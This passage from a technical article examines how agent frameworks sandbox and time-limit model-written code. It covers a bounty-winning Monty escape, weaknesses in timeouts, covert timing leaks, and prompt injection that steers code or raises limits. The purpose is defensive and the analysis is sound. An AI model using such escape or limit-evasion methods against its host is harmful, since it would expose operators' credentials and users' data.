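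According to its own description, OpenClaw also allows only plain data, such as text, numbers and lists, to pass between the program and the host. If a tool fails, OpenClaw converts the error to plain data too, so that no host object enters the program's environment.

Developers can combine these layers in other ways. In *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, Willison ran Monty inside WebAssembly, so a script would have to break out of both.

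### A public attempt to break Monty

In April 2026 Pydantic invited the public to attack the Monty interpreter. It ran Monty on a public server, placed a secret in an environment variable there and offered $5,000 to whoever read it. Hewitt (2026) reported in *Hack Monty* that almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 internet addresses led to 65 submissions.

Someone found the secret in less than 48 hours. Owen Kwan of the security company Veria Labs won the prize for being the first to report a way to run arbitrary code on the server. Pydantic also paid $300 to Stanislav Fort of the company AISLE for finding a weakness in the event's simulated file system, though that weakness was not enough to reach the secret.

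Kwan's attack combined two bugs that were far less serious separately. Monty is written in Rust, whose compiler rejects most memory errors. Programmers can mark a block of Rust code as `unsafe`, which turns off some of these checks and leaves them responsible for avoiding the errors. Monty's developers used `unsafe` in a few places. Python objects can refer to one another in any pattern, which fits badly with Rust's rules, and Hewitt says the safe alternatives would have made Monty slower and more complicated.

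The other bug was in the garbage collector, which frees the memory of objects a program no longer needs. Monty's collector sometimes freed objects that were still in use. In ordinary Rust code, this would probably have caused a crash or a wrong result. But the `unsafe` code relied on those objects staying in place, so a script could make Monty use memory that now held the attacker's data, a type of flaw called a use-after-free.

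The team had followed good practice by writing down the conditions its `unsafe` code needed and testing the code with Miri, a tool that detects memory errors in Rust. But the written conditions did not cover faults in the garbage collector itself. The fix, in version 0.0.16, made the collector keep every object that the `unsafe` code depends on. The developers then rechecked all the other `unsafe` blocks.

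### How much the bounty results prove

Hewitt wrote that the team had "more confidence than ever" in Monty and believed that no memory safety problems remained. He also took it as evidence of Monty's good design that more than a million attacks had produced only one such vulnerability.

The number of requests is weak support for this, because it averages roughly 2,300 per address and most of them probably came from automated programs trying small variations. The first break took under two days, for a modest prize, and that is better evidence of how hard Monty was to attack. The new confidence was also based on a review by the team that had missed the flaw the first time. Hewitt acknowledged that the garbage collector's design still did not rule out the same kind of omission.

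But the episode supports part of the case for Monty. The dangerous code was in a few marked blocks, so the developers knew where to look, and the repair was small. Flaws in a filter are often harder to contain, because the next one may be anywhere in the language or its libraries.

Three weeks later, Pydantic's founder was more cautious, writing in *Hack Monty 2* that the company was not claiming Monty was free of bugs and that 1.5 million requests did not cover every possible attack (Colvin, 2026). The same announcement includes a statement from Prefect, whose FastMCP software runs model-written code in Monty by default. Prefect chose Monty because it runs inside the host program and starts in microseconds, but noted that running inside the host also means "a sandbox escape is a host compromise".

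The second round opened on 30 May with a $10,000 prize funded by Pydantic, Prefect and Hugging Face. Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reports that nobody escaped or read either of the two secrets. Participants reported crashes and some edge cases in the resource limits, but none of these crossed the boundary.

This is better evidence than the first round because the attackers had a detailed account of the earlier flaw, twice the reward and more time. But the results don't include the number of participants, and someone who found an escape might have kept it secret, since a working attack on software that several companies use could be worth more than $10,000. The rules also excluded attacks that only crashed or overloaded Monty, so the result provides little evidence about availability.

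Monty has also changed a great deal since then. Pydantic says it now supports far more of standard Python, which means more code that could contain mistakes. A third round, with a prize of up to $20,000, ran through August and also covered escapes from shared folders. Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes*, the product page for a hosted version of Monty, mentions that this round took place but gives no result.

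For *pydantic-monty investigation*, Willison (2026) had the coding agent Claude Code examine Monty in May. Monty's limits on time, memory and recursion appeared to work as advertised, and unsupported features mostly produced clean errors. This outside check tested whether Monty behaves as documented, while the bounty tested whether a determined person could make it do something else.

### Monty moves out of the host process

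Between the first and third rounds, Pydantic moved Monty into a separate process, mainly, it says, to contain crashes. Hostile code can exhaust memory or overflow the interpreter's stack (the memory that keeps track of nested function calls). Either failure now ends only the child process instead of crashing the whole agent. The host can also kill the child process if Monty's own time limit fails.

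The Python and JavaScript packages for Monty no longer offer a way to run it inside the host process. Pydantic (2026) explains this change in the notes for version 1.7.0 of the Python package, released on 24 November, saying that a Monty process "can never be made fully crash-proof against memory errors" that hostile input triggers. Pydantic recommends that Rust developers use Monty's multi-process version too.

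The claim in the same notes that "your process is never at risk" is fair for crashes but too strong for escapes. Pydantic's *Worker execution* describes an escape as arbitrary native code running in the child process, and treats what happens next as outside the design's scope. By default, the child runs without a container or system-call filter. It starts without the host's passwords in its memory, but an attacker who takes it over can normally use the files and network connections available to its account. Since the host usually runs under the same account, the attacker may also be able to read the host's memory, depending on the operating system's settings.

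To save time, Pydantic by default reuses each child process for up to 1,000 sessions, which may belong to different users. An attacker who controlled a child process could see its later sessions. Pydantic advises developers whose users don't trust one another to start a new process for each session. It also offers a container image for developers who want the operating system to add another barrier.

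Pydantic sells Monty as a sandbox but decided not to rely on the interpreter alone, because it expects more bugs and wants them to do less damage. The decision doesn't mean that the interpreter failed as a sandbox, since nobody escaped in the second round.

### OpenClaw's change of default

By contrast, OpenClaw's Code Mode in May 2026 ran model-written programs only in QuickJS. In its documentation, OpenClaw classed this code as hostile and told the feature's maintainers not to use Node's `vm` module as the sandbox. If QuickJS failed to load, OpenClaw stopped the run.

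Sometime between mid-May and late October, OpenClaw made Node's `vm` module the default and moved QuickJS into a bundled plugin that operators have to select. The policy of treating model-written code as hostile therefore applies only when operators choose QuickJS.

| | Node executor (default) | QuickJS executor |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A new `vm` context in a worker thread | QuickJS in WebAssembly, in a worker thread |
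| Direct access to files, network and other programs | Guards hide it, but OpenClaw does not consider them a boundary | None |
| While a program waits for a slow tool | The program stays in memory | OpenClaw saves the program's state and restores it later |
| OpenClaw's description | Trusted execution on the host | Hardened isolation |

A program that escapes from the Node executor runs inside the Gateway process, which holds the agent's credentials.

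OpenClaw's new default is hard to justify for an agent that reads web pages or email. OpenClaw warns that prompt injection can influence what the model writes, and advises operators to choose QuickJS when a program must be isolated from the host. Operators now have to follow that advice to get the protection they had by default in May. The change affects only people who turned on Code Mode, which is off by default. Those who did so in the spring should check which executor they are now using.

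Even when an interpreter is sound, a program's tool calls can bypass an agent's other protections. A Microsoft package connects Monty to the company's agent framework, but *agent-framework-monty 1.0.0b261112* (2026) warns that the package does not support FIDES, a Microsoft security system that tracks where an agent's data came from and where it may go. Calls that a program makes from inside Monty bypass some of the agent's normal handling.

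### What Bashkit claims and leaves out

Bashkit also starts without access, but it runs shell scripts. Its *Threat Model* assumes that every script may be malicious. It lists more than 280 threats, by Bashkit's count, each with an example attack, the defense and a status.

Bashkit's developers claim that it prevents scripts from exhausting the host's resources, escaping to the host, learning its secrets and misusing its network connection. Many of the defenses work by leaving features out, such as any way to start a real program. Network access is off by default. A developer who uses Bashkit can permit certain websites but must list each by its exact name. Bashkit rejects patterns that cover all of a site's subdomains, because a script could leak a password by using it as a subdomain.

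Bashkit leaves some risks for the developer to handle. A script can read any password the developer passes to it in an environment variable. Script output shown on a web page without sanitizing could contain code that runs in a visitor's browser. Another accepted risk is that a script might learn something from small differences in response times. Bashkit lists a few other threats as only partly solved, including some slow text searches and errors in commands that handle accented letters or emoji.

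Such a detailed list is helpful because it shows which risks remain. But the developers rate their own defenses, and some of the ratings are generous. The list marks two problems with invisible characters in file names as "mitigated", even though the defense column reads "not detected". These problems are minor, but they are a reason to read the description of a defense and not just its status.

Memory is a more important weakness. Bashkit can run several customers' scripts in one process, and the defense it lists against one customer's script reading another's data is Rust's memory safety. Monty is also written in Rust, and Kwan's attack got past that protection through a small amount of `unsafe` code. Bashkit's defense holds only if its commands and the libraries behind them are all free of such flaws.

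One of those libraries is Monty, which Bashkit offers as an optional way to run Python. According to the threat model, Monty runs directly in the host process. Pydantic has since removed this arrangement from its Python and JavaScript packages. If a script escaped from Monty, Bashkit's simulated file system and network rules would no longer restrict it, because the attacker's code would be running as part of the host.

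### When an interpreter is enough

A filtered language may be enough for a script that the operator wrote, because the aim is to catch mistakes and the operator has no reason to attack the filter. This reasoning does not cover a script from a stranger, or code that a model writes after reading pages that anyone could have edited, so those need a separate interpreter.

Whether that interpreter should share the host's process depends on what an escape would expose. The speed and simplicity may be worth the risk for a program on a laptop that holds no passwords and serves one person. On a server that holds credentials for thousands of customers, one bug like the one Kwan found would expose them all, which is a good reason to run the interpreter outside the host's process.

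`count-words` is an easy case. It needs no files, network or host functions, so in a sound interpreter even a malicious version can't touch any of the user's data except the text it receives. It can still return the wrong numbers, and it can run forever because restricting its access doesn't limit its running time.

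## How does a per-call time limit stop a script, and when does it fail to?

Suppose a faulty version of `count-words` enters an endless loop, and the framework allows five seconds for each tool call. After five seconds the model may receive a timeout error, but the script may still be running, because some frameworks only stop waiting for it. Others send the script a request to stop, have the interpreter stop it, or kill its process. A setting such as `timeout: 5` looks the same in all four cases, but the mechanisms differ greatly in what they can stop.

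### The caller stops waiting

In the weakest design, the host runs the script in a second thread and gives up on the result after a while. In Python this takes a few lines:

```python
future = pool.submit(run_script)
try:
    return future.result(timeout=5)
except TimeoutError:
    return "The tool timed out"    # run_script is still running
```

A future is an object representing a result that isn't ready yet. In Python's *concurrent.futures*, the library this code uses, the timeout applies only to the wait for the result. After five seconds the waiting code gets an error, but the thread keeps running. Cancelling the future prevents the work only if it hasn't started.

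The abandoned script may keep using processor time until the host exits. If it was slow rather than stuck, it can also still act. For example, it may send an email a minute after the model received the error. By then the model may have called the tool again, so the recipient gets two emails.

Python has no standard way to kill a thread. In the forum discussion *How kill a Thread?*, a programmer waited for a thread with a five-second timeout and expected the thread to end when the timeout expired. Another participant explained that only the wait had ended. The opening post of *Cancel running work in ProcessPoolExecutor* complains that Python's worker pools can't stop work in progress either. If the workers are processes, the host can at least kill them.

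Python programmers often create a pool in a `with` block, which shuts the pool down automatically at the end. This makes the problem worse because, according to the Python documentation, the program can't leave the block until the pool's threads finish. If the lines above were inside such a block, the timeout error would occur after five seconds but couldn't leave the block until the script ended. If the script looped endlessly, the agent would hang forever despite its time limit.

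JavaScript programmers often write the same design as a race between two promises, which are objects much like futures:

```javascript
const result = await Promise.race([runScript(), rejectAfter(5000)]);
```

Here `rejectAfter` is a small function that produces an error after 5,000 milliseconds. The race works if the script is waiting for a web page. But a JavaScript program normally runs on one thread, so if the script loops without pausing, the timer cannot fire and no error appears after five seconds.

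### The host asks the script to cancel

The host can also send the script a request to stop, which the script has to notice:

```
host:    after 5 seconds, set cancelled = true

script:  while there is work left:
             if cancelled: clean up and stop
             do the next piece of work
```

A time limit disrupts well-behaved code least when it signals the script to stop, because the script can then close its files and finish or undo a half-made change. In asyncio, Python's library for running many tasks on one thread, cancelling a task raises an exception inside it the next time it pauses to wait for something.

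Asyncio's tasks take turns on one thread, so a task that never pauses prevents the code that would cancel it from running, and it never gets the cancellation exception. A task that does get the exception can catch it and continue. `asyncio.wait_for`, the usual function for setting a time limit, waits until the cancelled task has ended, so a task that keeps running can hold up its caller indefinitely.

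The software company HubSpot has a library that runs Python inside WebAssembly from a Java program, and its time limit does not always stop a script. When time runs out, the library reports an error to the caller and marks that copy of the interpreter as unusable. It tries to cancel the script with a Java thread interrupt, which takes effect only when the Python code calls a host function. HubSpot warns that "timeouts do not hard-stop Python" and that a loop of pure calculation keeps running on its thread. Enough of these loops would occupy every thread in the pool, and later calls would have to wait even if their own scripts were fine.

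### The interpreter checks while the script runs

An interpreter can stop a script without the script's help because it carries out each of the script's instructions. In simplified form:

```
for each instruction in the script:
    steps = steps + 1
    if steps is a multiple of 256 and clock() > deadline:
        stop the script
    carry out the instruction
```

The per-call time limit is polled, meaning that the interpreter checks the clock between instructions. This stops an ordinary endless loop, which keeps running new instructions. The limit can be late when one instruction starts a long native operation, which is compiled code that the interpreter runs as a single step. For example, sorting ten million items may count as one instruction, and unless the sorting code has its own checks, the interpreter can't check the clock until the sort is done.

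Standard Python has no per-call time limit, so developers build one from other features. The Fuzzing Book, an online textbook on software testing, uses an alarm signal on Unix and a debugging feature on Windows that checks a timer after each line of code. The timeout in scikit-sundae's *Source code for sksundae.utils._timeout* uses a thread to track the time and force an exit, but according to its notes, this may not work as expected in some edge cases.

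These methods usually stop a script by raising an exception, which the script may catch. A script that retries failed downloads could catch it by accident. Autonolas' *exec timeout* documents an agent framework that raises an exception derived from `BaseException`, which Python's common `except Exception` clause doesn't catch. That prevents most accidents, but a hostile author can use a broader clause that catches everything. Some interpreters can raise an error that no script can catch. QuickJS, for example, calls a host-supplied function, the interrupt handler, at intervals and raises such an error if the handler signals a stop.

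An interruption can also leave the script's data inconsistent. A script moving an amount from one record to another, for instance, might stop after changing only the first. *A lightweight cooperative timeout mechanism for synchronous code*, a proposal on Python's forum, would add a time limit to the language itself. Its prototype also adds a check to the text-matching engine, which already looks for signals every 4,096 iterations. A participant in the discussion objected that developers could choose where the interruption happens only in compiled extensions, not in ordinary Python code.

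Node's `vm` module has a timeout option that can stop an endless loop because the JavaScript engine checks for a stop request as it runs. By default, the limit covers only the script's initial run, so work queued through promises can run later, outside the limit. Developers can turn on a setting that runs this work within the timed call.

WebAssembly runtimes can build the checks into the compiled program. Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, offers two methods, called fuel and epochs:

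```
fuel:    start with 1,000,000,000 units
         the program spends about one unit per instruction
         when the fuel runs out, stop the program

epochs:  every 10 ms, the host adds 1 to a shared counter
         at each function call and each pass through a loop,
         the program compares the counter with its deadline
         if the counter has reached the deadline, stop the program
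```

With fuel, the same program with the same inputs stops at the same place on a busy machine as on an idle one, so a developer can reproduce the failure. But a fixed amount of fuel lasts longer on a slow machine. Epochs follow real time and slow the program down less, since the program only has to compare two numbers, but the stopping point varies from run to run. The host has to enable either method. Neither can stop a program while a host function is running, because the host function isn't part of the WebAssembly program.

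When an interpreter is compiled to WebAssembly, fuel and epoch checks also apply to its built-in operations. If a script sorts a long list, for example, the interpreter's sorting code is WebAssembly, so it consumes fuel and passes through the same checks as the rest of the interpreter. This mostly eliminates the long native operations that delay an ordinary interpreter's checks.

### The host kills the process

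If the script runs in its own process, the host can have the operating system end it:

```
child = start_process(script)
if child is still running after 30 seconds:
    send SIGTERM            # asks the process to end
    wait 5 seconds
    if child is still running:
        send SIGKILL        # the kernel ends it
```

GitHub requires this sequence, including the five-second pause, for shell, Python and Go tools. A process can use the pause to save its work, or it can ignore SIGTERM, but it can't ignore SIGKILL, which stops even endless loops, native operations and code that catches every exception. A script with a 30-second limit can therefore run for a little over 35 seconds. It can run longer if it is stuck inside the kernel, for example on a failing network drive, because SIGKILL may not take effect until the kernel's operation ends.

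When the time limit expires, the host still has to send the signal. Willison's *Running Python code in a subprocess with a time limit* shows code that waits a tenth of a second for a search program and then kills it in a separate step, because the program keeps running after the wait ends. In Python, `subprocess.run` kills the child process when its timeout expires, while `communicate` raises an error and leaves the child running.

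If the host kills only the script, separate programs that the script started, such as a large download, may keep running. The host can put the script and the programs it starts into one process group and kill the whole group, but a program can leave its group. Killing a container ends every process inside it.

OpenClaw's Code Mode runs its scripts in worker threads, which Node can terminate from outside. Termination stops the thread's JavaScript, but only after any native operation in progress returns, and any programs the thread started keep running.

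Even a clean kill doesn't undo what the script has already done. The script may leave a half-written file, and any cloud job it started will usually keep running. In the agent framework Strands Agents, the error raised after such a kill, *SandboxTimeoutError*, includes whatever the process had printed by then. That output can help a person or the model work out how far the script got before anyone runs it again.

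The code that enforces the limit can also get stuck. In *Local agent shell tool call hangs indefinitely*, a user of Cursor's toolkit for coding agents reported that some shell commands stayed in the "running" state indefinitely, despite a declared 30-second limit. The program responsible for the commands still responded to other requests, but its channel for running shell commands appeared to have deadlocked. This is one user's report of an intermittent fault, but it is a good reason to test a limit with a command that never ends before relying on it.

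A time limit is also weaker if the model can change it. According to *My Python Script Timed Out*, a support page for the agent platform Gumloop, Python scripts have a fixed limit of 300 seconds per call. Shell commands have 60 seconds by default, but the agent can set a different limit for each command, which is useful for long jobs. However, instructions hidden in a web page could persuade the model to raise the limit, so the limit restrains a hostile command only if the platform also enforces a maximum.

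### How Monty combines checks with a kill

Monty uses checks inside the interpreter to stop ordinary scripts that exceed the time limit, and it kills scripts that the checks miss. It has no default time limit, so the developer has to set one. Without one, an endless loop runs until something else stops it.

According to Pydantic's *Resource limits*, Monty's main loop reads the clock every 256th instruction. When time is up, it stops the script with an error that the script can't catch. It also checks the time whenever a script finishes or calls the host, so a script that overran between checks still fails instead of returning its result late. Some native operations have checks of their own, and others have none:

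| Operation | When Monty checks the clock |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | Every 256th instruction |
| Going through a collection item by item | Every 64th item |
| Searching binary data for a sequence | Every 64 KiB, or every two lengths of the sequence if that is longer |
| Raising an integer to a power with a modulus | Never for smaller calculations, which take up to about 0.2 seconds on a laptop; between steps for larger ones |
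| Changing text to upper or lower case | Never |
| Comparing nested structures that share parts | Possibly never, if each level has fewer than 64 items |

Pydantic accepts that changing the case of text runs without checks because the time grows only in proportion to the size of the text, which Monty's memory limit caps. The comparison in the last row is a more serious problem because its time can grow exponentially with the depth of nesting. The memory limit doesn't help there, since the comparison uses little extra memory.

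Let B be the time budget and U the longest stretch between two checks. If only the checks can stop the script, its running time T satisfies

T ≤ B + U.

With a budget of one second, a simple loop stops almost on time, and a calculation that runs for 0.2 seconds without a time check can extend the run to 1.2 seconds. The nested comparison could run for hours without a check, so the maximum run time is still the budget plus the unchecked time, but that maximum is too long to be useful.

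For these cases the host keeps a deadline of its own, which Pydantic's *Resource Limits*, a separate guide for developers, describes. The host allows the script its budget plus a grace period G, which is one second by default. If the child process is still running the script after that, the host kills it. If D is the time the host takes to notice the overrun and complete the kill, then

T ≤ B + G + D,

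no matter what the script is doing. With a one-second budget and the default grace, a comparison that would take an hour ends shortly after two seconds.

The grace period gives Monty's own checks time to work. If the script reaches a check before the grace period ends, the host gets an ordinary timeout error and the child process survives. Otherwise, the host loses the whole session, including variables from earlier code. Pydantic therefore advises a grace period well above the longest expected gap between checks. A longer grace period also lets a stuck script run longer, so the operator of a server with many users may prefer a shorter one and accept losing a session now and then.

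Pydantic doesn't promise a maximum for D. The host polls its deadlines, and a slow logging function or a large reply from the child can delay enforcement. The formulas also leave out the time Monty spends parsing and compiling the script, before its clock starts, and the time the script spends waiting for a host function, when the clock pauses. Pydantic's *Pools* offers a real-time deadline, `request_timeout`, which is off by default and restarts after each call to the host.

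Pydantic says the checks exist to give ordinary programs a graceful error and "are not the safety boundary". Killing the process provides the guarantee. A Rust program that still runs Monty inside its own process can't kill Monty without killing itself, so only the first formula applies.

Pydantic advises developers to discard the session after a script times out, even if the child process survives, because Monty may have stopped halfway through an operation and left the session's data inconsistent. The developer has to discard the session, because Monty will otherwise accept more code in it and give that code a new time limit.

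### Wall time and CPU time

Whether a script is stopped also depends on whether the limit counts wall time or CPU time. Suppose a script needs 0.8 seconds of CPU time and has a limit of one second. On an idle machine, it finishes in time under either kind of limit. On a busy machine that gives it only a quarter of a processor core, it takes 3.2 seconds to finish. A CPU-time limit allows this, but a wall-time limit stops the script after 0.25 seconds of work, although nothing is wrong with it. On a shared server with wall-time limits, one customer's heavy script can therefore make other customers' scripts time out.

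A CPU time limit fails to stop a script that is waiting, because waiting uses almost no processor time. A script waiting for a reply from a server that has stopped responding could run for days without reaching a one-second limit. CPU time is also harder to count when a script has several threads. Four busy threads can use four seconds of CPU time in one second of real time, and a limit that counts only the main thread would miss three of those seconds.

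Monty measures wall time by default and can measure CPU time instead on Linux. In CPU mode, the host reads the child process's CPU time from the operating system every 5 milliseconds, because an attacker who had taken over the interpreter could falsify the child's own report. Pydantic also requires developers who choose CPU time to set a `request_timeout`, which always uses wall time and so ends a process that is stuck waiting. This combination suits shared servers, where the wall deadline can be long because the CPU limit catches endless loops. On a severely overloaded machine, though, a healthy script can still reach the wall deadline first.

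### The time limit in smolagents

Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation* describes a 30-second limit in the local executor, which developers can turn off. It defines the limit as the maximum time "allowed for code execution" but doesn't specify what happens to code that is still running when the limit expires. Because the executor runs inside the host's process, the host can't kill it without ending that process too. If the host only stops waiting for the thread running the code, the code may keep running.

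The executor's cap on operations already stops most endless loops. According to a comment in *python executor*, a program that builds on smolagents, the caps are 10 million operations and one million passes through a `while` loop. The comment also states that smolagents has no limit on elapsed time, which is no longer true. However, a call to a library function can count as a single operation even if it takes an hour. The time limit is therefore most needed for long library calls, which an in-process limit is also least able to stop.

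Developers can test their version by setting the limit to one second and running a program that sleeps for ten seconds, then calls a harmless host function. If the timeout error takes ten seconds to appear, the host is waiting for the code to finish. If the error appears after one second but the program still calls the host function later, the host has stopped waiting but left the code running. In either case, to enforce the limit, the developer needs to run the executor in a separate process and kill that process when the time limit is reached.

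### GitHub's conflicting rules for JavaScript tools

Version 1.1.0 of GitHub's draft rules for MCP Scripts contains these passages on time limits for JavaScript tools:

| Part of the draft | What it provides for JavaScript tools |
|---|---|
| List of settings | The `timeout` setting applies only to shell, Python and Go tools |
| Timeout configuration | JavaScript tools run in-process and have no timeout enforcement |
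| Execution isolation | JavaScript tools must have limited execution time |
| Runtime timeout requirements | Every language's handler, including JavaScript's, must stop a tool at a configurable limit |
| Complete example | A JavaScript tool sets `timeout: 120` |

No server can follow all of these rules. The passage giving JavaScript tools no timeout may describe the existing software, while the stricter passages may describe what GitHub wants it to do. The draft's compliance levels fit that reading, because the lowest level requires JavaScript tools but not timeout handling. The draft also gives two default limits for the other languages, 30 seconds in one place and 60 in another.

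An author who copies the example could reasonably expect the tool to stop after two minutes. But if the server runs the tool on its main thread and relies on a timer there, an endless loop will keep the timer from firing. The server also won't be able to send the timeout error that the draft requires or answer calls to other tools. To meet the stricter rule, the server would have to let the JavaScript engine interrupt the script, or run the script in a worker thread or separate process that it can stop.

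The draft's retry rules add another risk. GitHub gives a timeout as an example of a temporary failure, after which the caller may retry, normally for up to three attempts in total. If the server stops waiting for a slow JavaScript tool but leaves it running, the second attempt runs alongside the first, and `create-issue` could create two identical issues. GitHub makes the caller responsible for preventing such duplicates, but a timeout error doesn't show whether the first attempt is still running.

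Until GitHub resolves the conflict, authors who need a dependable time limit should write the tool in shell, Python or Go. The draft consistently requires the server to kill tools in those languages when they exceed their limit, and authors can avoid the conflicting defaults by setting `timeout`.

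## What can a script still do within its time limit?

Even if the host stops every script at exactly 30 seconds, with none of the delays or stuck threads that weaken time limits in practice, a malicious script can still send a password to a stranger in its first second. The agent can also call the same script again as soon as it stops.

### What a time limit guarantees

Computer scientists define denial of service by how long users wait. Virgil Gligor proposed the definition in the early 1980s, and *A Formal Specification and Verification Method* (Yu and Gligor, 1988) states it for groups of authorized users. One group denies a service to another if it makes the service unavailable to them for longer than the service's intended waiting time. The users can be processes as well as people. According to lecture slides from UC Davis (2026), the first group also includes anyone with access to the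 service, whether or not the security policy grants it. A script looping on the host's main thread therefore counts as a member of the first group, even though nobody meant it to take over the thread.

How long is too long depends on the service. NIST's glossary entry *denial of service (DoS)* gives a range from milliseconds to hours. If an agent must answer messages within a minute, a 30-second limit on each call keeps one stuck script from making it miss that deadline. Three stuck scripts in a row can still make a message wait 90 seconds, because the limit doesn't restrict the number of calls. Yu and Gligor argue that a service generally can't prevent such delays by itself, and that its users must also obey rules about how they call it.

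Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and ends the program before a forbidden one. Write P(σ) if a run σ of the program is acceptable. The rule must meet three conditions:

1. The monitor can judge each run by itself, so the program obeys the rule exactly when P(σ) holds for every run σ.
2. Nothing that happens later can repair a violation. If P(τ) fails for a partial run τ, it fails for every continuation of τ.
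3. Every violation shows up after finitely many steps. If P(σ) fails, it already fails for the first i steps of σ, for some i.

Rules that meet all three conditions are called safety properties. Access control is one, because a run breaks the rule the moment it attempts a forbidden operation.

A ban on leaking information does not meet the first condition. Suppose a malicious `count-words` hides four digits of an account number in the last decimal places of the mean word length. A monitor can only observe that the script received a text and returned a number, as the honest version does. Someone would have to compare the script's results for other texts to tell whether the number contains a secret. A monitor can prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as forbidding all output, but that would also block harmless results.

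Gligor's maximum waiting time is a safety property, but Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce it only if the wait is counted in execution steps. A monitor can stop a program from taking steps, but it can't stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this distinction precise by separating actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks. For example, a monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failed login" by blocking logins, but it can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because blocking actions doesn't produce a delivery.

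A host can stop a script after 30 seconds, but it can't guarantee that the user gets a word count by then, because stopping a slow script produces only an error.

### Leaks from a confined program

The problem of leaks is older than either result. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Even if the program can't read anything else, it may do its job badly or pass the data to the program's owner. Unlike bad work, which shows up as wrong results, a leak usually leaves no sign.

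Lampson listed ways a program can leak data. An obvious one is to write a file that the program's owner can read. He also listed what he called covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. For example, a program can vary how heavily it loads the machine while another program measures the slowdown. It can also encode data in the amount of time it uses, if the program's owner sees the bill.

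A time limit does little to stop a script from leaking data through how long it runs. Suppose an observer can measure the length of each call to within 10 milliseconds. Under a 30-second limit, the script can choose among 3,000 lengths, which conveys log₂ 3,000, or about 11.5 bits, per call. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take 23 calls, or 39 under a one-second limit.

Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine everything that enters such a channel. A host could do this by returning every result after exactly 30 seconds, but then even `count-words` would take that long. Lampson acknowledged that enforcement might add a lot of overhead and suggested limiting the channel's capacity as an alternative that would add less. Yu and Gligor warned that limits on resources can create new channels. If two scripts share a quota, one can signal to the other by using it up or leaving some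 free.

A time limit protects availability by restricting how long one call can occupy the thread or process it runs on, but it doesn't control what the script reads, changes or sends in that time.

### Fast harms and slow ones

The table compares how long four harmful actions take with two time limits. The speeds are round numbers assumed for a laptop on a good connection, not measurements. Sending a key takes four round trips of a tenth of a second each: one to look up the server's address, one to connect, one to set up encryption, and one to send the request and get a reply.

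| Action | Assumed speed | In 30 seconds | In 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a 64-character key to a stranger's server | 0.4 seconds each | 75 times | 2 times |
| Delete a file | 1 millisecond each | 30,000 files | 1,000 files |
| Upload the user's files | 10 megabytes per second | 300 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Guess a six-digit login code | 10 guesses per second | 300 guesses | 10 guesses |

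Under a 30-second limit, the script could send the key 75 times, and sending it once is enough to leak it. No usable limit would protect the file, and to keep the key from leaving, the host would need a limit of about 0.3 seconds, which would also stop every legitimate script that fetches a page from a server equally far away.

The time limit helps against slow attacks. At 10 megabytes per second, uploading a 50-gigabyte archive takes 5,000 seconds, so a 30-second call can copy only 0.6% of it. At 10 guesses per second, trying all one million possible login codes takes almost 28 hours, and the 300 guesses that fit in one call have a 0.03% chance of finding the right one. But an attacker who can't take everything can start with the most valuable files. A list of 10,000 customers may fit in one megabyte, which uploads in a tenth of a second.

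A cap on volume is more precise than a time limit. Ada's *Limits and best practices*, a guide to code tools on a customer-service platform, allows ten network requests per run and up to one megabyte per response. If each guess needs its own request, a script gets ten guesses per run, however fast the website answers. Ada also restricts requests to domains on a list, which would stop a script from sending the key to a stranger's server.

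Rules about actions can stop harms that happen too quickly for a time limit to prevent. In one of Schneider's examples, the monitor forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. The rule applies however long the message takes to send. But the monitor has to detect every way of sending a message, and Schneider warned that some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The rule would also stop a legitimate script that reads a report and emails it to the user.

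### Limits that restart with every call

An attacker who can't finish a slow job in one call may be able to continue it in the next. The 50-gigabyte upload would take 167 calls of 30 seconds each, provided the script can tell where the previous call stopped.

Legitimate jobs are split across calls in the same way. Gumloop states that its limits are "not cumulative across a conversation" and advises users whose scripts time out to divide the job. A script that has to process 10,000 rows can handle 1,000 per call, with a new 300-second limit each time. Gumloop also ends a session after ten minutes without tool activity or output, but an agent that keeps making calls never reaches that limit.

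Ada limits each run to about five seconds of computing and about 65 seconds in total, including network calls. The next table shows what these limits allow over 200 calls. The last column assumes the platform can run ten calls at once.

| Limit on each call | 200 calls, one at a time | 200 calls, ten at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds (Ada, computing) | 16 minutes 40 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds |
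| 30 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 65 seconds (Ada, total) | 3 hours 36 minutes 40 seconds | 21 minutes 40 seconds |
| 300 seconds (Gumloop, Python) | 16 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |

Running calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the work. If each 30-second script keeps one processor core busy, 200 of them use 100 minutes of processor time either way. Running them ten at a time occupies ten cores for ten minutes, which could slow everything else on a small server.

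*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes a malicious tool server that leads an agent to call the same tool repeatedly and write long arguments each time, while the agent still completes the user's task. The study measures model output rather than time, but both add up the same way. If each turn is capped at M and the attack lasts n turns, the total can reach nM.

*OverServe* (2026) reports that a tool can cause the same problem even when its answers are true. In one test, an agent running a Qwen model had a tool that reported the status of a background job. When nothing was changing, the agent made five tool calls, including one to the status tool. When updates kept arriving, it made 40 calls, 36 of them to the status tool, and reached its cap of 40 turns in every run. With another tool, the number of calls rose from five to 42, and the agent still passed all the checks on its task. A per-call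 time limit doesn't prevent this, because it only ends individual calls that run too long.

A host can limit the total by giving the whole task a budget and deducting from it:

```
remaining = 600                      # seconds for the whole task

before each call:
    limit = min(30, remaining)
    if limit is 0: refuse the call
    remaining = remaining - limit    # reserve the time

after each call:
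    remaining = remaining + (limit - time_used)
```

If 200 scripts each try to run for 30 seconds, this budget allows 20 calls in total. The host has to reserve the time before each call starts. Otherwise it could grant the same last 30 seconds to ten parallel calls, which would then use 300 seconds.

Monty has one time budget for each piece of code the host submits and another for each stretch between calls to the host. Each budget restarts with the next piece or stretch, so neither limits a session's total execution time. Pydantic advises developers who want a total limit to add up the execution time that Monty reports and end the session themselves.

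### Clocks that stop while a script waits

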